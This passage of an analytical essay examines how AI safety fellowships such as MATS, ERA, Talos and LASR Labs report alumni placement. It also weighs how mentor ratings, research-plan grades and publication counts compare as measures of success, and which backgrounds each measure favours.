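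None of these posts gives a method. In 2024, MATS told a reader that it was looking up each alumnus's employer. If the 80% comes from looking up everyone, it is much better evidence than a survey with a low response rate. It is also close to the 78% of respondents who were in alignment work in the 2024 survey, though that survey's results are consistent with a true share anywhere from 36% to 90%.

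The other 80% figure comes from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*. Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships and judged that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He used no formal definition and asks readers to treat the result as directional. The profiles also include current participants. If he counted them as working in AI safety, that raised the figure even though they had not found jobs.

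Clay estimates that his profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. If they cover half, the true share in AI safety lies between these limits:

nobody else in AI safety: 0.5 × 0.80 = 40%

everybody else in AI safety: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 = 90%

If the profiles cover a third of alumni, the share in the field could be anywhere from 27% to 93%, though somewhere in the middle is more plausible. If the missing alumni were half as likely to be in the field as those Clay found, the share would be between 53% and 60%. One reader of Clay's post compared the 218 MATS profiles with the 446 fellows MATS claims, and suspected that many of the missing people had left AI safety and no longer bothered to list MATS. The reader also suggested, as a less likely explanation, that senior people might remove it to avoid unwanted messages.

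The two 80% figures partly describe the same people, since a third of Clay's profiles are from MATS, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek doubts that the share for all such fellowships is much above 80% and sees several reasons it might be lower, especially for programmes that are short or remote or that admit people less committed to the field.

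Clay's results on movement between programmes are more reliable because they don't depend on judging what counts as a safety job. Of the 647 people, 80 (12.4%) had done another fellowship before the one he was studying, and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. He was surprised that the first figure was so low, and took it to mean that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of programmes. The true figure is probably higher, since he thinks people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

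Among the MATS alumni he found, 15.1% had done another fellowship before MATS and 6.9% did one after. For ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, the figures were 9.5% and 20.2%. Moving from ERA to MATS is a good outcome, but a programme that counts only jobs would record it as a failure, and MATS would get the credit if the fellow later found a job. ERA's placement rate could therefore be lower than MATS's even if the two took people with identical degrees.

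Clay says that PIBBS, one of the nine fellowships, recruits people with PhDs, while others welcome newcomers. He gives only the overall rate of 80%. A separate rate for each fellowship would allow a rough comparison by degree, although it would not distinguish the effect of a PhD from the effect of the programme.

### Placement figures from other fellowships

The most carefully described count comes from Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, a large mentored research programme. In an announcement of new funding, Kairos said that around 80 people had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It went through its records of all past participants, had an AI agent search for those now in the field, and checked each match by hand. The manual checks would remove people the agent had wrongly included but wouldn't find anyone it had missed, so 80 is more likely to be too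 low than too high.

Kairos doesn't say how many people it started with. SPAR alone expected to accept more than 500 in its latest round, so the success rate is probably low, though many SPAR participants are students at an early stage. Kairos presumably has records of the 80's degrees or courses of study and could sort them by background.

Talos, the European policy fellowship, said in its appeal for donations that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) had moved into roles that contribute directly to AI safety. It doesn't explain how it decided which roles qualify. Talos calls its success "independently validated", citing a 2025 survey in which AI safety organisations ranked it second as a source of policy talent. That ranking reflects employers' opinions of the programme and doesn't confirm the placement figure.

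LASR Labs reports the highest placement rate, 90% of alumni from earlier cohorts, but gives no counts or method. The figure covers alumni who "have gone on to work" in AI safety or security, which would include anyone who has since left. LASR also says its participants have ranged from undergraduates to engineers with ten years at Google and people with PhDs in chemistry or physics. If 90% of such a mixed group did succeed, background can't have mattered much to placement there, because too few people failed for any large group to have done badly. LASR would need to publish the counts for readers to check this.

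Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, has 129 alumni and names some of their employers, but it doesn't give a placement rate. It tells applicants that a good match with a mentor can often matter more than their overall background, an impression based on running seven cohorts. Pivotal reports that fellows rate it 8.8 out of 10, but warns that such scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact.

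ERA says it has supported more than 200 fellows. Its *Alumni outcomes* page names 27 alumni who were chosen because they work on reducing risks from advanced AI, along with their employers. At least one entry is out of date. It places an alumna at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a longer profile on the same page says she now works at Microsoft.

The table compares each programme's own count of its alumni with the number of profiles Clay found. The two counts are from different dates, so the coverage is approximate.

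| Programme | Alumni, by its own count | Profiles Clay found | Placement claim | Method given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 446 | 218 (49%) | about 80% | none |
| Talos | 83 | 62 (75%) | 70% | none, but gives the counts |
| Pivotal | 129 | 67 (52%) | no rate | none |
| ERA | over 200 | 84 (at most 42%) | no rate | none |
| LASR Labs | not stated | not included | 90% | none |
| Kairos | not stated | not included | about 80 people | automated search, then manual checks |

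Clay's coverage was much better for Talos, which focuses on job placement, than for ERA, which is mainly a research fellowship. People looking for policy jobs may have more reason to keep a LinkedIn page up to date. If so, his sample contains too many people from policy backgrounds and too few academics, who often rely on a university web page.

### How weakly the measures agree

The choice of success measure matters more if different measures pick out different people. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the grades for MATS fellows' research plans, which were only weakly related to mentors' ratings. MATS also compared the grades with the publication tracker, and the table gives the rank correlations for both comparisons.

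| Cohort | Plan grade and mentor rating | Plan grade and having published | Plan grade and number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | +0.23 (72 fellows) | +0.08 (76 fellows) | +0.03 |
| 8.0 | +0.11 (98 fellows) | −0.03 (100 fellows) | −0.04 |
| 9.0 | +0.06 (86 fellows) | +0.04 (87 fellows) | +0.04 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.23, means that reviewers and mentors would put two randomly chosen fellows in the same order only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average correlation across the three cohorts, weighted by size, is about 0.13 for mentor ratings (95% interval roughly zero to 0.25) and about 0.03 for having published. MATS calls the correlations with publication modest but generally positive, which is a generous description of numbers this close to zero.

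MATS offers several explanations. Its reviewers used new, more ambitious criteria in cohort 9.0, which may measure something mentors don't look for, such as how far a project would reduce risks from AI. The samples are also small. MATS concludes that mentor ratings are the cleaner signal of whether a fellow did well, and that plan grades shouldn't replace them. The evidence supports the second conclusion, but it doesn't show that mentor ratings are accurate, because the analysis never compares them with publications or jobs.

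Mentor ratings have a weakness of their own. The four scores behind each rating mostly rise and fall together, and MATS measured how far a single underlying factor could account for them. The factor carried 62% of the variation in cohort 6.0, 60% in 7.0, 66% in 8.0 and 69% in 9.0. If the four scores had been unrelated, it would have carried only a little over 25%. When the factor draws about equally on all four scores, as this one does, its share can be turned into the average correlation between any two of them:

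(4 × 0.62 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.49

The average ranges from 0.47 to 0.59 across the four cohorts. A mentor's score for a fellow's domain skill is therefore much more closely related to the same mentor's score for the fellow's commitment to AI safety than to a reviewer's grade for their research plan.

MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of somebody raises every score they get. That is plausible, but fellows who are good at one thing may also be good at the others, and one mentor's scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Some fellows had more than one evaluation, which MATS averaged. MATS could use the separate evaluations to check whether mentors agreed about which of a fellow's qualities were strongest. If they did, the four scores would contain more than a general impression.

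### Which backgrounds each measure favours

Publication counts favour people who arrive with a research record. Reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records contributed most to MATS's models of later publication, although those models were badly overfitted. Counting publications also favours people who stay in universities, where careers depend on papers. A fellow who joins OpenAI and works on confidential research may publish nothing for years and so rank below a doctoral student with one workshop paper.

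Publication counts can favour either experienced researchers or newcomers, depending on what counts as a publication. Arb Research looked up 101 AI Safety Camp participants. Of these, 67 had written something about AI or AI safety (including forum posts), 48 had a publication in either field, and 21 had published for the first time since the camp. Counting forum posts helps newcomers because anybody can write one. Counting only first publications helps them much more because it excludes anybody with an earlier paper.

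In some programmes, publication counts are nearly useless for comparing participants. LASR puts people into teams of three or four, and each team works towards a paper. If every team finishes its paper, every participant has a publication, so an undergraduate and a physicist on the same team look equally successful.

Placement counts favour people who are free to take a job. Almost half of the MATS fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort were studying for a degree, and many of them would have gone back to finish it. Suppose a programme has ten doctoral students and 20 other fellows. Three of the students take safety jobs, five return to theses on AI safety and two return to unrelated theses, while 11 of the others take safety jobs. If the programme counts only jobs, the students' success rate is 30% and the others' is 55%. If it also counts doctoral research on safety, as LASR appears to, the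 students' rate rises to 80%.

In MATS's follow-up of its spring 2024 extension, 61% were working on AI safety if only full-time work is counted, and 83% if any safety-related work is counted. Yet MATS reported only 6%, or one person, at technical safety organisations. Independent researchers and doctoral students account for much of the difference. MATS treated any paid position as employment, including a place at a university, so students who returned to funded doctorates counted as employed.

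Placement also favours experienced people, because employers short of supervisors prefer them. It favours people who live where the jobs are, too. In the survey at the end of the same extension, a third to a half of the fellows who answered raised concerns about visas or location, such as the small number of jobs outside the San Francisco Bay Area. A programme that recruits internationally could therefore have a lower placement rate for reasons unrelated to its participants' education.

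Mentor ratings favour people who already know the field. Two of the four scores, half of the total, are for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. An experienced machine-learning researcher who is new to AI safety could do excellent work and still get a middling rating, while a less skilled fellow who has spent two years in student groups on the subject starts with an advantage on those two scores.

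Surveys favour people who have stayed in touch. Alumni who work in the field meet MATS staff at events and use its online discussion groups. Engineers who went back to ordinary software companies have less reason to answer a survey, so it may miss many of them. Readers can't tell whether this happened in the 2025 survey, because MATS hasn't published respondents' degrees or earlier jobs.
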